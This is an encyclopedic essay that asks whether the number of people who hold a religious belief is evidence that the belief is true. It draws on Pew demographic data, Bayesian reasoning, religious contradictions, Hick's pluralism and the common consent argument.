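# Whether widespread religious belief is evidence of its truth

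## The facts of religious diversity and what counts as evidence

About three in four people in the world identify with a religion. Christianity has about 2.3 billion adherents and Islam about 2 billion. Believers have sometimes offered numbers like these as a reason to think that their religion is true, or at least that some god exists (philosophers call the latter the common consent argument). Critics usually reply that the number of people who believe a claim can't settle whether it is true. Whether the number of believers bears on a religion's truth at all is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Answering it requires knowing roughly who believes what, and what makes one fact evidence for another.

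### The size of the main religions

The main recent source for the size of each religious group is *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, which the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published in June 2025. Its latest figures are for 2020.

| Group | Share of world population | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 2.3 billion |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 2.0 billion |
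| Religiously unaffiliated | 24.2% | 1.9 billion |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 1.2 billion |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 324 million |
| Other religions | 2.2% | about 170 million |
| Jews | 0.2% | 14.8 million |

The unaffiliated are people who call themselves atheist, agnostic or "nothing in particular". "Other religions" includes Sikhs, Jains, Daoists, Baha'is and followers of many folk religions.

No group comes near a majority, and for any given religion, at least 71% of humanity does not belong to it. The rows are also broad, with Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians in one and Sunni and Shiite Muslims in another. Tong (2026) points out in *Religious Diversity Around the World* that scholars have no agreed way to subdivide them, and that Christianity could make three groups or several hundred. A single tradition, meaning a religion or a branch of one with its own doctrines and accepted stories,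 can therefore be much smaller than its row.

Tong found, however, that in 194 of 201 countries and territories, at least half the population falls into one of the seven categories, and in 43 of them at least 95% does. Someone who judged their religion's popularity by their neighbours would often conclude that nearly everyone shared it.

Pew Research Center combined more than 2,700 sources to make the count. Censuses were the main source for places with 42% of the world's people, and general surveys, which typically question 1,000 to 3,000 people, for another 44%. Most of these asked some version of "What is your religion, if any?" Where a survey covered only adults, the demographers often assumed that children share their mother's religion. In some countries, most importantly India, they had to project forward from old data. Pew Research Center (2025) explains in an appendix that India's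 2020 figures start from the 2011 census. Since 95% of the world's Hindus live in India, the Hindu row is mostly a projection.

Other demographers get different totals. In October 2026 the World Christian Database cut its estimate of the Christian share in 2025 from 32.2% to 30.9%, partly because its researchers had reassessed the number of Christians in China. A summary from the Overseas Ministries Study Center, which studies world Christianity, puts the religious share of humanity at 88%, against Pew's 75.8%. The difference of nearly a billion people is too large to be rounding or sampling error, and the totals depend heavily on what demographers decide to count.

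### Affiliation and belief

Pew Research Center's table groups people by how they describe themselves, "regardless of their beliefs and practices". A self-described Christian who doubts every line of the creed is therefore counted as a Christian, and a regular worshipper who claims no religion is counted as unaffiliated.

Some people who identify as Christian don't believe in God, and some people with no religious affiliation do. Pew Research Center surveys from 2024 found that only 58% of self-identified Christians in Sweden say they believe in God, compared with about three-quarters in France, Germany and Hungary. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious ‘Nones’ Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) reports that 92% of unaffiliated adults believe in God in Brazil, 45% in the United States and 9% in Hungary. Even a small change in the question affects these figures. A different American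 survey, which asked about "God or a universal spirit", found 54% instead of 45%.

China is the largest case. Only 10% of Chinese adults identified with any religion in a 2018 survey, and 4% with Buddhism, but in another survey that year 33% said they believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva (a figure many people in China worship much as they do Buddha). Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) attributes the discrepancy partly to language. The usual Chinese word for religion, *zongjiao*, refers to organised religion with clergy and official oversight, and many people regard burning incense or praying at a temple as custom. Political caution probably also lowers the share who report a religion. If a third of China's 1.4 billion people counted as Buddhists, they would outnumber the 324 million Buddhists Pew counts worldwide.

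So the claim that two billion people believe a religion is somewhat overstated. A third of the world's Muslims are under 15, and in many countries demographers inferred the religion of such children from their mothers'. Affiliation figures also don't measure how many members accept a distinctive doctrine, one that their tradition affirms and its rivals deny, such as the Christian teaching that God is a Trinity of three persons. The headcount is best treated as a rough upper limit on how many people believe such a doctrine, though it may well be too low for a vaguer claim, such as that some god or spirit exists.

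### Credence and Bayes' rule

Suppose the numbers were exact. What could they show?

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a claim a credence, and measure it from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain this afternoon is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. On the standard account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a fact is evidence for a claim exactly when learning the fact should raise one's credence in the claim.

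How much evidence should raise our confidence in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Say a colleague walks into a windowless office with a wet umbrella. If that happens on 60% of rainy mornings and 3% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio for rain is 60 divided by 3, or 20.

Bayes' rule turns this into a new credence. It is simplest in terms of odds, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online reference page, states it in that form:

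prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, the prior odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.83.

The same calculation applies to a religion, but there is no equivalent of a weather record to supply the probabilities. It requires estimating how probable it is that a religion would gain two billion followers if its teachings were true, and how probable if they were false. A large following would be less surprising if there were a god who wanted followers, but people also pass on false beliefs, and a false religion might spread just as well. People who respond correctly to the same evidence can still disagree if they began with different credences. With a likelihood ratio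 of 3, chosen only for illustration, a credence of 0.5 should rise to 0.75, one of 0.1 to 0.25, and one of 0.01 to just below 0.03.

Bayes' rule does not determine what credences a person should start with, and Bayesians disagree about whether anything does. Subjective Bayesians allow any internally consistent starting credences. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as that people spread their confidence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. This disagreement matters a great deal in religion because people's starting credences differ so widely.

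Evidence makes a claim more probable than it was, but need not rule out the possibility that the claim is false, as proof does. Smoke from a chimney is evidence that somebody is at home, though they may have gone out and left the fire burning. Even someone with a sound proof can have reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* describes someone who has a correct mathematical proof but then hears from expert mathematicians that it contains a subtle flaw. That person should arguably become less confident, even though the experts are wrong.

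### How further evidence can defeat a reason

What a person should believe depends on their total evidence, meaning everything relevant they have to go on, so a single piece of evidence never settles it. A timetable that lists a bus at 8.10 is a good reason to expect one, but not for someone who has also seen a strike notice at the stop.

Philosophers call a later piece of evidence that weakens an earlier reason in this way a defeater, and following John Pollock they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is new evidence that a belief is false. An undercutting defeater is new evidence that the grounds of a belief do not support it, whether or not the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) illustrates both with a man who says his name is Fritz. A credible witness's statement that he is really called Leopold is a rebutting defeater. Evidence that he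 is a pathological liar is an undercutting defeater, because his word is then no longer a reason to think he is Fritz, though he may still be. A defeater can itself be defeated, for instance by evidence that an enemy invented the story about his lying.

An example with invented numbers illustrates a difference that matters for religion. Suppose the man is at a party where guests like to play tricks, and you know that he is one of five strangers, exactly one of whom is called Fritz. Before he speaks, your credence that he is Fritz should be 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If he introduces himself as Fritz and you give that a likelihood ratio of 16, your odds rise to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

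- *Undercutting.* You learn that he would have said "Fritz" whatever his name was. The likelihood ratio of his statement falls from 16 to 1, and you are back at 0.2.
- *Rebutting.* An old friend of his tells you that he is Leopold, and you give this a likelihood ratio of 1/64. Your odds drop from 4 to 1 to 1 to 16, a credence of about 0.06.

An undercutting defeater by itself can at most cancel the support that a piece of evidence added, while a rebutting defeater can push credence below where it began. Showing that people would hold a religious belief whether or not it was true removes the support that its popularity seemed to give, but does not show that the belief is false.

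### Any evidence, strong evidence, and what to believe

Arguments about the number of believers often run three questions together:

1. Are the numbers any evidence at all?
2. If they are, how strong is that evidence?
3. What should a person believe, all things considered?

In Bayesian terms, the number of believers is some evidence for a religion if its likelihood ratio is above 1, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence. What to believe overall also depends on the prior odds and all the other evidence. Statisticians and philosophers measure the two separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* has one family of measures for how much a new piece of evidence adds and another for how well the total evidence supports a claim. The person above whose credence rose from 0.01 to just under 0.03 counted the number of believers as evidence and still reasonably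 disbelieved the religion.

Even one person's belief can count as some evidence that it is true. In *Religious Disagreement*, the philosopher Helen De Cruz imagines Dan learning that Kabita, whom he knows to be thoughtful, is a Buddhist. He may reasonably think that Buddhist ideas about rebirth and enlightenment are less outlandish than he had supposed, and that he may be missing something. It would be odd, though, for Kabita to cite her own belief in this way. De Cruz adds that in many cases even the opinion of someone less well placed to judge is slight evidence.

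Widespread belief in a religion can be evidence both for and against its truth. Philosophers distinguish evidence that bears directly on a claim from evidence about how well people have judged it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* describes a religion whose own teachings make wide agreement surprising. If nearly everyone accepted that religion, their agreement would count directly against it. But the same agreement could also raise one's trust in the way people form religious beliefs, and so support the religion. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

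### The appeal to popularity

Logic textbooks list the appeal to popularity, or *argumentum ad populum*, among the fallacies. The argument is that if most people, or a great many, believe a claim, then it is true. This fails as a proof because the premise can be true and the conclusion false. For many centuries, for example, most people who had an opinion thought that the Sun went round the Earth. The exceptions are claims that agreement makes true, such as claims about what a word means.

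A person who rejects a religion because many people believe it makes the same mistake as someone who accepts it for that reason.

But the smoke from the chimney fails the same test, as does all other evidence that leaves room for error. Saying that popularity proves nothing means only that it leaves such room. Many textbooks make the much stronger charge that the appeal to popularity is a fallacy of relevance, which suggests that popularity has no bearing on truth. That would make the likelihood ratio exactly 1, which is wrong as a general rule. If 95 of 100 residents say that the town library opens on Sundays, it probably does, because they would be much less likely to say so if it stayed shut.

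The charge is sometimes right. If the same hundred residents were asked which way up a coin had landed inside a sealed box, a majority for heads would not be evidence that it had landed heads, since they would have answered the same way however it landed. The residents are as honest and numerous as before, but this time the facts had no influence on their answers. A critic who treats religious belief like these guesses has to argue that it would have been just as likely to spread as it did if it were false, while a believer who cites the numbers has to argue that it would have been less likely to.

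## What follows when large religions contradict one another

Christians who recite the Nicene Creed affirm that Jesus died by crucifixion. Most Muslims deny it, because they read verse 4:157 of the Qur'an as teaching that his enemies neither killed nor crucified him but only thought they had. This disagreement supports a short argument:

1. Christians hold, as a matter of creed, that Jesus died by crucifixion.
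2. Muslims, on the usual reading of the Qur'an, hold that he did not.
3. Either he did or he did not.
4. So one of the two beliefs is false, and each is the standard belief of a tradition of about two billion people.

Premise 2 is the easiest to challenge. Some Muslim scholars take the verse to deny only that Jesus's enemies were responsible for his death, and affiliation figures overstate how many people hold a particular doctrine. But even if only a quarter of each group held the standard view, about half a billion people would still be wrong.

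*The incompatibility problem and religious pluralism beyond Hick* (Ruhmkorff, 2013) gives several other examples of contradictions between religions, including one about what happens after death. Hindus and Buddhists, who make up 19% of the world's population, traditionally believe that people are usually reborn on earth. Christians, Muslims and Jews, who make up about 55%, traditionally believe that they are not. Again, at least one of these widespread beliefs is false.

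Jesus either died on a cross or did not, so one of the Christian and Muslim beliefs about the crucifixion is true and the other is false. This shows that two billion people can be wrong, but also that beliefs held by that many people are not always wrong. In other religious disagreements, both sides could be wrong. For example, Christians believe that God is a Trinity and some Hindus believe that God is an impersonal reality, but there might be no God at all.

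### How many people are outside the true religion

If Christianity's distinctive doctrines are true, 71.2% of people do not belong to the religion that is right. The figure is 74.4% for Islam, 85.1% for Hinduism and 99.8% for Judaism. Christianity is the largest religion in Pew Research Center's count, so if any one religion is right in its distinctive doctrines, at least 71.2% of people do not belong to it.

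Critics of religion can't use this sum to support their view. If every religion's distinctive doctrines are false, the 75.8% of people who identify with a religion all belong to a mistaken one. An unbeliever therefore has to place slightly more people in a mistaken tradition than a Christian does. Most people reject any given position on religion, so the sum gives no one a reason to switch to another.

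If one religion is true, people outside it can still be right about some things. Benton, in *Disagreement and Religion*, points out that if exactly one divine being created the universe, then Jews, Christians and Muslims are all right about that, whichever of them is right about Jesus.

The American philosopher William Alston held that religious experience is as legitimate a ground for belief as the senses are. People in every major religion form beliefs this way. In *The Epistemological Challenge of Religious Pluralism* (1997), the British philosopher John Hick argued that if at most one of the resulting belief systems is true, then religious experience generally produces false beliefs, and Alston must treat Christianity as the sole exception. Alston held that, without a neutral way to tell which religion is right, a Christian should "sit tight" with a practice that works. Hick replied that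 someone born into a devout Muslim or Hindu family could say the same.

Hick's argument is strong against whole systems of doctrine but weaker against the beliefs they share. If a personal God exists, then Muslims, Jews and Christians whose experiences led them to believe in one were right about that, even if most of them went on to describe God wrongly.

### The 1/n limit on credence

Contradiction also limits how confident anyone can reasonably be in any one doctrine. If at most one of n doctrines can be true, a person's credences in them should add up to no more than 1. If the evidence also supports them all equally, each should get the same credence, which can be at most 1/n. The limit is 0.5 for two such doctrines and 0.2 for five.

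The limit is lower still if all of them might be false. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that none of the five is right has 0.7 left to divide among them, an average of 0.14 each.

The difficulty remains even when one religion's claims are better supported than those of its rivals. Schellenberg (2013), in *Religious Diversity and Religious Skepticism*, starts from the fact that a claim is false if any of its alternatives is true, so the probability that it is false is the sum of their probabilities. If you give the Trinity a credence of 0.3 and each of seven rivals 0.1, you think the Trinity is three times as likely as any one rival, but you should still think it is probably false, because the rivals add up to 0.7. More detailed doctrines have more alternatives.

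Schellenberg adds that hardly anyone has studied the rival religions closely enough to estimate their probabilities, and concludes that we should be in doubt about every detailed religious claim. He applies the same reasoning to naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Naturalism competes with every religion, and most naturalists know little about most of them.

A believer can try to avoid adding up the probabilities of rival religions. Someone with strong enough reason to believe in the Trinity can validly infer that its rivals are false without examining each one, just as someone who sees their keys on the table needn't work out how likely they are to be in each coat pocket. Schellenberg objects that believers know their own religion from the inside and the others mostly from reading. He thinks they should get to know the others as lived religions before relying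 on this inference, and suspects that a lifetime might not be long enough to do so.

That seems too demanding as a general rule, since a doctor may reject homeopathy without having practised it. But the doctor can point to clinical trials, which anyone can check. A believer whose main reason is a powerful sense of God's presence knows that people in other religions report powerful experiences too. The inference is only as good as the believer's grounds for thinking their own evidence is better than their rivals'.

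### When support is really equal

The 1/n limit applies only if the doctrines have equal support, which is a substantial claim. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, quoted by Cottingham in *The Epistemic Implications of Religious Diversity*, calls the main secular challenge to religion "an argument from symmetry". The argument is that the doctrines are inconsistent and believers in each have much the same sort of grounds. A believer can answer by pointing to an asymmetry. Alston thought it would help if the historical evidence for Christianity turned out to be much stronger than that for Judaism or Islam, though Hick notes that Alston did not claim that it was. A Muslim could look for an asymmetry in the Qur'an. Such evidence has to be judged case by case, because the existence of disagreement doesn't show whether it is any good.

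Not knowing how to compare the doctrines doesn't justify treating them as equally supported, since the result would depend on how we count them. If we consider only Christianity and Islam, and assume for simplicity that one of them is true, treating them equally gives each a credence of 0.5. If we instead divide Christianity into Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant branches and Islam into Sunni and Shiite ones, treating the five branches equally gives each 0.2, so Christianity gets 0.6 and Islam 0.4. Christianity becomes more probable only because we divided it into more branches. Vainio's *Religious Disagreement in Analytic Theology* counts more than 200 major Protestant denominations, so the effect could be made much larger.

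The same problem affects critics who count an enormous number of religions. In an essay published by Internet Infidels, Raymond Bradley criticizes Pascal's wager (the argument that it is prudent to bet on God) because Pascal considered only Catholicism and its denial, when there are countless other religions. This is a fair objection to Pascal, but a long list of religions lowers the credence of any one of them only as far as the others deserve some credence, and a religion that somebody has just made up deserves almost none.

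The limit does apply to anyone who has compared several religions and found them equally well supported. For example, someone who thinks that Christians, Muslims and Hindus have equally good grounds for their distinctive doctrines can't consistently give any of the three sets of doctrines a credence above one third.

### General claims have more backers than specific ones

People who disagree about the details may still agree on something more general. Anthropologists use the term High God for a supreme being who created or governs all reality. Christians, Muslims and Jews traditionally believe in one, and so do many Hindus. More than half the world therefore believes, at least nominally, that there is a High God. At most 28.8% believe that God is a Trinity, and some groups who call themselves Christian, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, reject that doctrine.

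Benton gives a reason to treat the two claims separately. Imagine that nine people independently agree on a claim but disagree about further details, while a tenth denies the claim. The disagreement among the nine is little reason to suspend judgment about what they agree on. If nine witnesses report that a car hit a cyclist but disagree about the car's colour, and a tenth says there was no car, there probably was a car. But if the nine also disagreed about the street, the time of day and whether the victim was cycling or walking, we would start to wonder whether they had seen anything. It also matters whether they reached their views independently.

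The table uses invented credences to show how much the agreement would support the Trinity if it were good evidence for a High God. It gives the agreement a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a High God of any kind.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A High God who is a Trinity | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| A High God who is strictly one | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Some other High God | 0.10 | 0.16 |
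| No High God | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Credence in a High God rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a likelihood ratio of 4. Credence in the Trinity rises only from 0.10 to 0.16, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, because the same evidence supports rival kinds of High God just as well. A Christian who argues from the number of people who believe in God to the truth of Christianity therefore needs other evidence to complete the case.

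Even that small rise may be too large. Kelly (2011) observes in *Consensus Gentium* that many atheists and agnostics regard the divisions among theists as evidence against theists' more specific doctrines. If we count the belief of two billion Muslims as evidence for a High God, we should also ask whether their denial of the Trinity is evidence against it, because it would be inconsistent to count their opinion only where they agree with us.

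A believer can make a claim more popular by removing the content that others reject, but this also makes it less informative. Someone who learned only that a High God exists would not know whether Jesus died on the cross, whether people live again on earth, or how God wants to be worshipped.

### Whether the contradictions are real

These arguments would all fail if the religions did not really contradict one another. Some theologians hold that statements of faith express attitudes such as trust or hope, and so are neither true nor false. Vainio grants that much of religious life consists of such attitudes, but holds that most religions also make enough factual claims to conflict. That seems right for the crucifixion, which both sides treat as an event that either happened or didn't.

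Others make truth relative. Ruhmkorff describes the philosopher Victoria Harrison's proposal that a claim is true relative to a conceptual scheme, roughly if it would survive ideal inquiry that began from that scheme. "Jesus is the Son of God" might be true in the Christian scheme and false in the Islamic one, and it would make no sense to ask whether it is true independently of any scheme. Ruhmkorff objects that atheism and the view that only one religion is right might then each be true in a scheme of its own, which would make it unclear what people in the debate disagree about.

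The best-known proposal is Hick's religious pluralism, the view that more than one religion is correct and that none has a special status. In *Religious Pluralism and Salvation* (1988), Hick argued for this view from the effects of religion on people's lives. He thought that each of the great religions offers a way from self-centredness to a life centred on an ultimate reality, which he called the Real. He found versions of the golden rule in Hindu, Buddhist, Confucian, Jewish, Christian and Muslim texts, and saw no good reason to believe that any one religion produces more love and compassion than the rest.

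Hick borrowed from Immanuel Kant to explain how people with such different beliefs could be equally in touch with the Real. Kant distinguished the world as it is in itself from the world as it appears to us, and Hick argued that nobody experiences the Real as it is in itself. A Christian at prayer experiences it through Christian concepts as a heavenly Father, and a Hindu practising a certain kind of meditation experiences it as the impersonal Brahman. Hick compared this to a mountain that looks different from different sides. On this view, "God is three persons" is true of the Real as Christians experience it, and "God is strictly one" is true of the Real as Muslims experience it.

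Hick's theory doesn't affect the argument at the start of this section, because he applied it only to conceptions of the ultimate. He thought that questions about our origin and destiny, such as whether we live once or many times, have true answers, but that we don't need to know them for salvation. Ruhmkorff explains that on historical questions, too, Hick accepted that some people are right and others wrong. So even if Hick is right about the Real, Christians and Muslims still can't both be right about the crucifixion, and Buddhists and Jews can't both be right about rebirth.

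The main difficulty with Hick's account of doctrines about God is that it avoids the contradiction by changing what believers mean. Alston objected that most religious people take their beliefs to describe the ultimate as it really is, and Hick agreed that they do. On Hick's theory, the Real is in itself neither personal nor impersonal, so Muslims and Christians who believe that God really is a personal creator are mistaken. Ruhmkorff partly defends Hick by pointing out that, for Kant, the world as it appears to us is the world of science and everyday life, so truth about appearances is not trivial. But most believers want to know whether God would be personal if there were no people to think so.

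Pluralism is also much less popular than the religions it is meant to reconcile. Benton notes that almost no major religion teaches that the others are equally true, which is surprising if pluralism is correct. For the 1/n limit, Hick's pluralism counts as another rival doctrine.

Hick's evidence is also thin. He himself called the information about how well people in different religions behave "haphazard and impressionistic". A lack of evidence that one religion does better does not show that they all do equally well, and an atheist could explain similar moral results by pointing out that people everywhere have to live together. Pluralists must also decide which religions to include. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Religious Diversity* observes that they nearly always exclude some, often by discussing only the prestigious ones.

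### Whether Christians and Muslims believe in the same God

The opposite worry is that believers in different religions agree less than they seem to, because they may use the word "God" to refer to different things. Whether they do is disputed, and the answer depends on what makes a word refer to something.

On the most widely accepted theory of names, people can be badly wrong about someone and still be talking about that person. If one neighbour thinks Anna is a retired judge and another thinks she is a burglar, they disagree about the same woman. Kelly points out that if "God" refers in this way, Christians and Muslims can share a belief that God exists despite their differences. A Muslim who became a Christian would have changed her mind about God, much as a physicist who adopts a new theory of the electron is still theorizing about electrons.

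The philosopher Mark Johnston argues that "God" works more like a title with a built-in description than like a name, which leaves less room for believers to be wrong about God and still refer to him. The supporters of two rival claimants may both toast "the rightful king", but they have different men in mind, and a claimant with no right to the throne isn't the king however many people call him so. If Johnston is right, it is doubtful that devout people in very different religions worship the same God or share a belief in him. Kelly recognizes that this would threaten the idea that billions of people hold one belief that atheists lack. He is inclined to think that they do hold one, but adds that a proper answer would require settling difficult questions about reference.

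Christians and Muslims contradict each other whether or not they mean the same being by "God". If they do, they disagree about whether that being is a Trinity. If they don't, they still disagree, because each side believes that there is only one God.

Whether Christians and Muslims use "God" as a name for the same being also matters less than it first appears when counting the people who believe in a High God. A Christian and a Muslim can both believe that a supreme being created the world, just as both groups of toasting courtiers believe that there is a rightful king, whoever they have in mind.

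## The argument from common consent

More people believe in a High God than in any distinctive doctrine, so an argument from numbers is most likely to succeed for that belief. Philosophers and theologians used such arguments for about two thousand years, but most had given them up by the end of the nineteenth century. A few have recently revived them. Most of the new versions claim only that widespread belief in God is some evidence that God exists.

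### From Plato to Mill

In Book X of Plato's *Laws*, the character Clinias offers to prove that there are gods by pointing out that everyone, Greek or not, believes in them. Kelly cites this as an early explicit statement of the argument. *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God* (Hunt 2022) quotes a fuller one from Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*. One of Cicero's characters argues that belief in gods must be innate because people hold it whatever their education, customs or laws, and that whatever everyone naturally agrees on must be true.

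Christian writers kept both steps of the argument, inferring from the universality of belief that it was innate, and from its innateness that it was true. De Cruz quotes John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, who held in 1559 that God had implanted an awareness of himself in every human mind. Atheists were an obvious problem for this view. According to Edwards's *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* (1967), the seventeenth-century French philosopher Pierre Gassendi dismissed them as "intellectual monstrosities" or "freaks of nature". But dismissing atheists does not make belief in God universal.

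John Locke attacked the argument in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He pointed to atheists in the ancient world and to travellers' reports of whole nations with no notion of God. He added that even a universal idea need not be innate, since everyone has an idea of the sun from seeing it.

This last point weakens the argument less than Locke supposed, and may even strengthen it. Kelly compares two imaginary worlds. In one, everybody is born believing in God. In the other, nobody is, but everybody comes to believe by adulthood in response to experience. Kelly thinks the agreement is probably better evidence in the second world, because in the first it might be an accident of evolution.

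David Hume objected in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757) that religious belief is not an instinct. Real instincts, such as self-love, are found in every nation and always have a definite object, but religious belief is neither universal nor uniform. Hume traced it to people's fear of events they could neither explain nor control. De Cruz points out that Hume, too, relied on unreliable travellers' reports.

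John Stuart Mill asked why an innate belief should be true. The only reason he could think of was that God made our minds and would not deceive us, which assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Edwards describes a later version, by the Catholic writer G. H. Joyce, that avoids this circular reasoning. Joyce held that nearly all people had reached belief in God by reasoning, so if they were wrong, nobody could trust human reason about anything. Edwards replies that most people probably learned the belief as children instead, and that reason might fail on this subject and still work well on others.

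Mill conceded "a certain presumption of the truth" to any widely held opinion until someone finds another cause for its popularity. Modern versions of the argument start from roughly this position.

### Why other people's beliefs can be evidence

In Kelly's main example, you think the recycling lorry comes tomorrow, but this morning you see that everyone else on the street has put their bins out. Unless something very odd is going on, you should change your mind.

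Other people's beliefs can be evidence even when those people know nothing that you don't. Suppose ten people work separately on the same arithmetic problem, and the other nine all get 138 while you get something else. Kelly says you should usually accept 138, even if you know you are the best of the ten at arithmetic. You could easily have made a mistake, whereas nine people working separately would hardly ever all make the same one.

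Agreement between just two people, rather than nine, can be enough to outweigh your own answer. Suppose you get such problems right 95% of the time, two friends each get them right 80% of the time, and anyone who is wrong is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. If your friends work separately and agree on an answer that differs from yours, theirs is about eight times as likely as yours to be correct.

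Whether a consensus is evidence depends on what explains it. Kelly imagines framing a butler for a crime so skilfully that everyone else reasonably concludes that the butler did it. Their agreement gives the framer no reason to think the butler guilty, because the framer knows that planted evidence produced it.

Mill thought that a person capable of judging the question should give widespread belief little weight as evidence. He called such evidence "second-hand" and said it is merely a reason to look for the reasons behind the general opinion. Kelly replies that Mill noticed only one of its uses, which is to stand in for evidence we haven't seen. Mill is right that seeing that evidence ourselves would be better. But other people's beliefs also help us check whether we have understood the evidence we have. If you add up a column of figures and three colleagues get a different total, you have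 reason to doubt your answer even though you already have all the figures. In the same way, a philosopher who has read every argument about God can still misjudge them.

In *The Common Consent Argument*, Matheson also concedes to Mill that someone who believes in God only because others do won't understand why the belief is true, which is a real loss. But a belief can be reasonable without that understanding, as most people's beliefs about vaccines are.

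Kelly accepts that people can create evidence for a claim just by believing it, though this can seem suspicious. If everyone in a group happens to make the same mistake in a calculation, each should become more confident on hearing the others' answers. Their agreement is misleading evidence, but they have no way of knowing that.

### God as the best explanation

Kelly treats the step from "most people believe it" to "it is true" as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a claim because it would account for the facts better than its rivals would. Matheson sets out the argument in this form:

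1. Belief in God is very common.
2. God's existence would be a good explanation of why it is so common.
3. It would be a better explanation than any available rival.
4. So God exists.

The premises could all be true and the conclusion false, as with any inference of this kind. Kelly recommends the weaker conclusion that common belief is a significant piece of evidence for God. An atheist could accept this and still think that the evil in the world is stronger evidence against God. Kelly does not endorse the argument, and calls his own discussion "quite inconclusive".

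One objection to premise 2 is based on divine hiddenness. If God existed and wanted people to know it, we might expect everybody to believe, so God's existence would be a poor explanation of a world with so many unbelievers. Matheson responds by imagining that he hires a gardener to clear the weeds from his yard while he is away, and comes home to find only 60% of them gone. He expected a much better job, but the gardener is still the best explanation of why there are fewer weeds.

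A gardener is a good explanation for the weed-free yard because weeds seldom disappear by themselves. The analogy helps the believer only if belief in God would seldom become common without being true, which is the question premise 3 raises. Critics have proposed many debunking explanations, which account for the belief without assuming it is true. Kelly points out that a plausible rival explanation weakens the argument even before anyone has shown it to be correct, though he has little confidence in any proposed so far.

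### What the evidence does to a credence

Suppose, for example, that someone has a credence of 0.1 that God exists, and that belief in God would become widespread with probability 0.5 if God existed and 0.1 if not. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. They give a likelihood ratio of 5, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 5 to 9. The person's credence rises from 0.1 to about 0.36, so they should still think that God probably does not exist, but be much less sure of it.

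The result depends heavily on how common belief would be without God. The table keeps the other two inputs the same.

| Probability of widespread belief if there is no God | Likelihood ratio | Credence in God afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |

If widespread belief is evidence for God, as in the first row, then its absence would have been evidence against God. With the same inputs, someone who learned that belief was not widespread should have lowered their credence from 10% to about 6%.

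Meierding's *The Consensus Gentium Argument* (1998) gives a Bayesian version of the argument from common consent. The evidence is that a majority of people believe in an all-powerful and all-knowing personal being. Meierding assigns such a majority a probability of 0.3 if the being exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises Meierding's starting credence of 0.5 to 0.75. A starting credence of 0.1 would rise only to 0.25.

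Meierding also divides the possibilities into four, each with a prior probability of 0.25: a benevolent all-powerful God, an all-powerful God who is not benevolent, gods of limited power, and no gods. If majority belief has a probability of 0.5 given a benevolent God and only 0.01 given no gods, with the other two in between, the credence in a benevolent God doubles to 0.5 and the credence in no gods falls to 0.01. Meierding then tries figures closer to what a critic might accept, 0.9 for a benevolent God and 0.4 for no gods. With these, the credence in a benevolent God rises only to 0.38, and the credence in no gods falls only to 0.17.

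The equal starting credences can be challenged here just as they could for the branches of Christianity and Islam. The bigger question is why majority belief would be so improbable without gods. Meierding argues that if there were no gods, prayers would go unanswered, and groups that waited for divine help would lose out to more realistic ones. This assumes that believers rely on prayer instead of effort, but a farmer who prays for rain can also dig a well.

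Meierding also excludes theories about the social benefits of religion from the estimate, because their authors already knew how common religion was. This sensibly avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it doesn't justify ignoring everything else we know about psychology and how ideas spread. If we include that knowledge, 0.1 may be much too low.

### The argument from self-trust

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for the value of common consent without comparing explanations. The argument in Zagzebski (2013), *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, runs roughly as follows:

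1. I want the truth, and I can't help believing that I am able to find it.
2. I can't prove that my faculties, such as perception, memory and reason, are reliable without using them, so I have to trust them without proof.
3. Other people have the same faculties, and many use them as conscientiously as I do.
4. It would be inconsistent to trust my own faculties and not theirs, other things being equal.
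5. So another person's belief gives me some reason to share it, and the belief of a great many people, many of them unconnected with one another, gives me more.
6. A great many people all over the world, in all periods, have believed in a deity.
7. So I have some reason to believe in a deity.

Zagzebski allows that anything a person trusts more can defeat this reason. She also says that if a million people all got a belief from one person, their number may add nothing.

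The most disputed step is premise 4. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that we have to find out by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances. De Cruz quotes Fricker's comparison with someone who escapes a predator by running across a rotten-looking bridge. That person had no choice but to trust the bridge, and can consistently refuse to cross similar bridges later. In the same way, we have to trust our own minds but can choose whether to trust other people's.

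Zagzebski can reply that other minds are not unfamiliar to us, since we learn by observation that they work much like ours. Even so, the argument can't give other people's beliefs about God more weight than I would give my own judgment about God. If I trust my eyes about the weather but have very little trust in my hunches about why there is a universe, consistency requires me to have very little trust in other people's hunches about it too. Zagzebski's wording allows for this, because she says that a shared belief counts only if I trust the respects in which the other person and I are alike.

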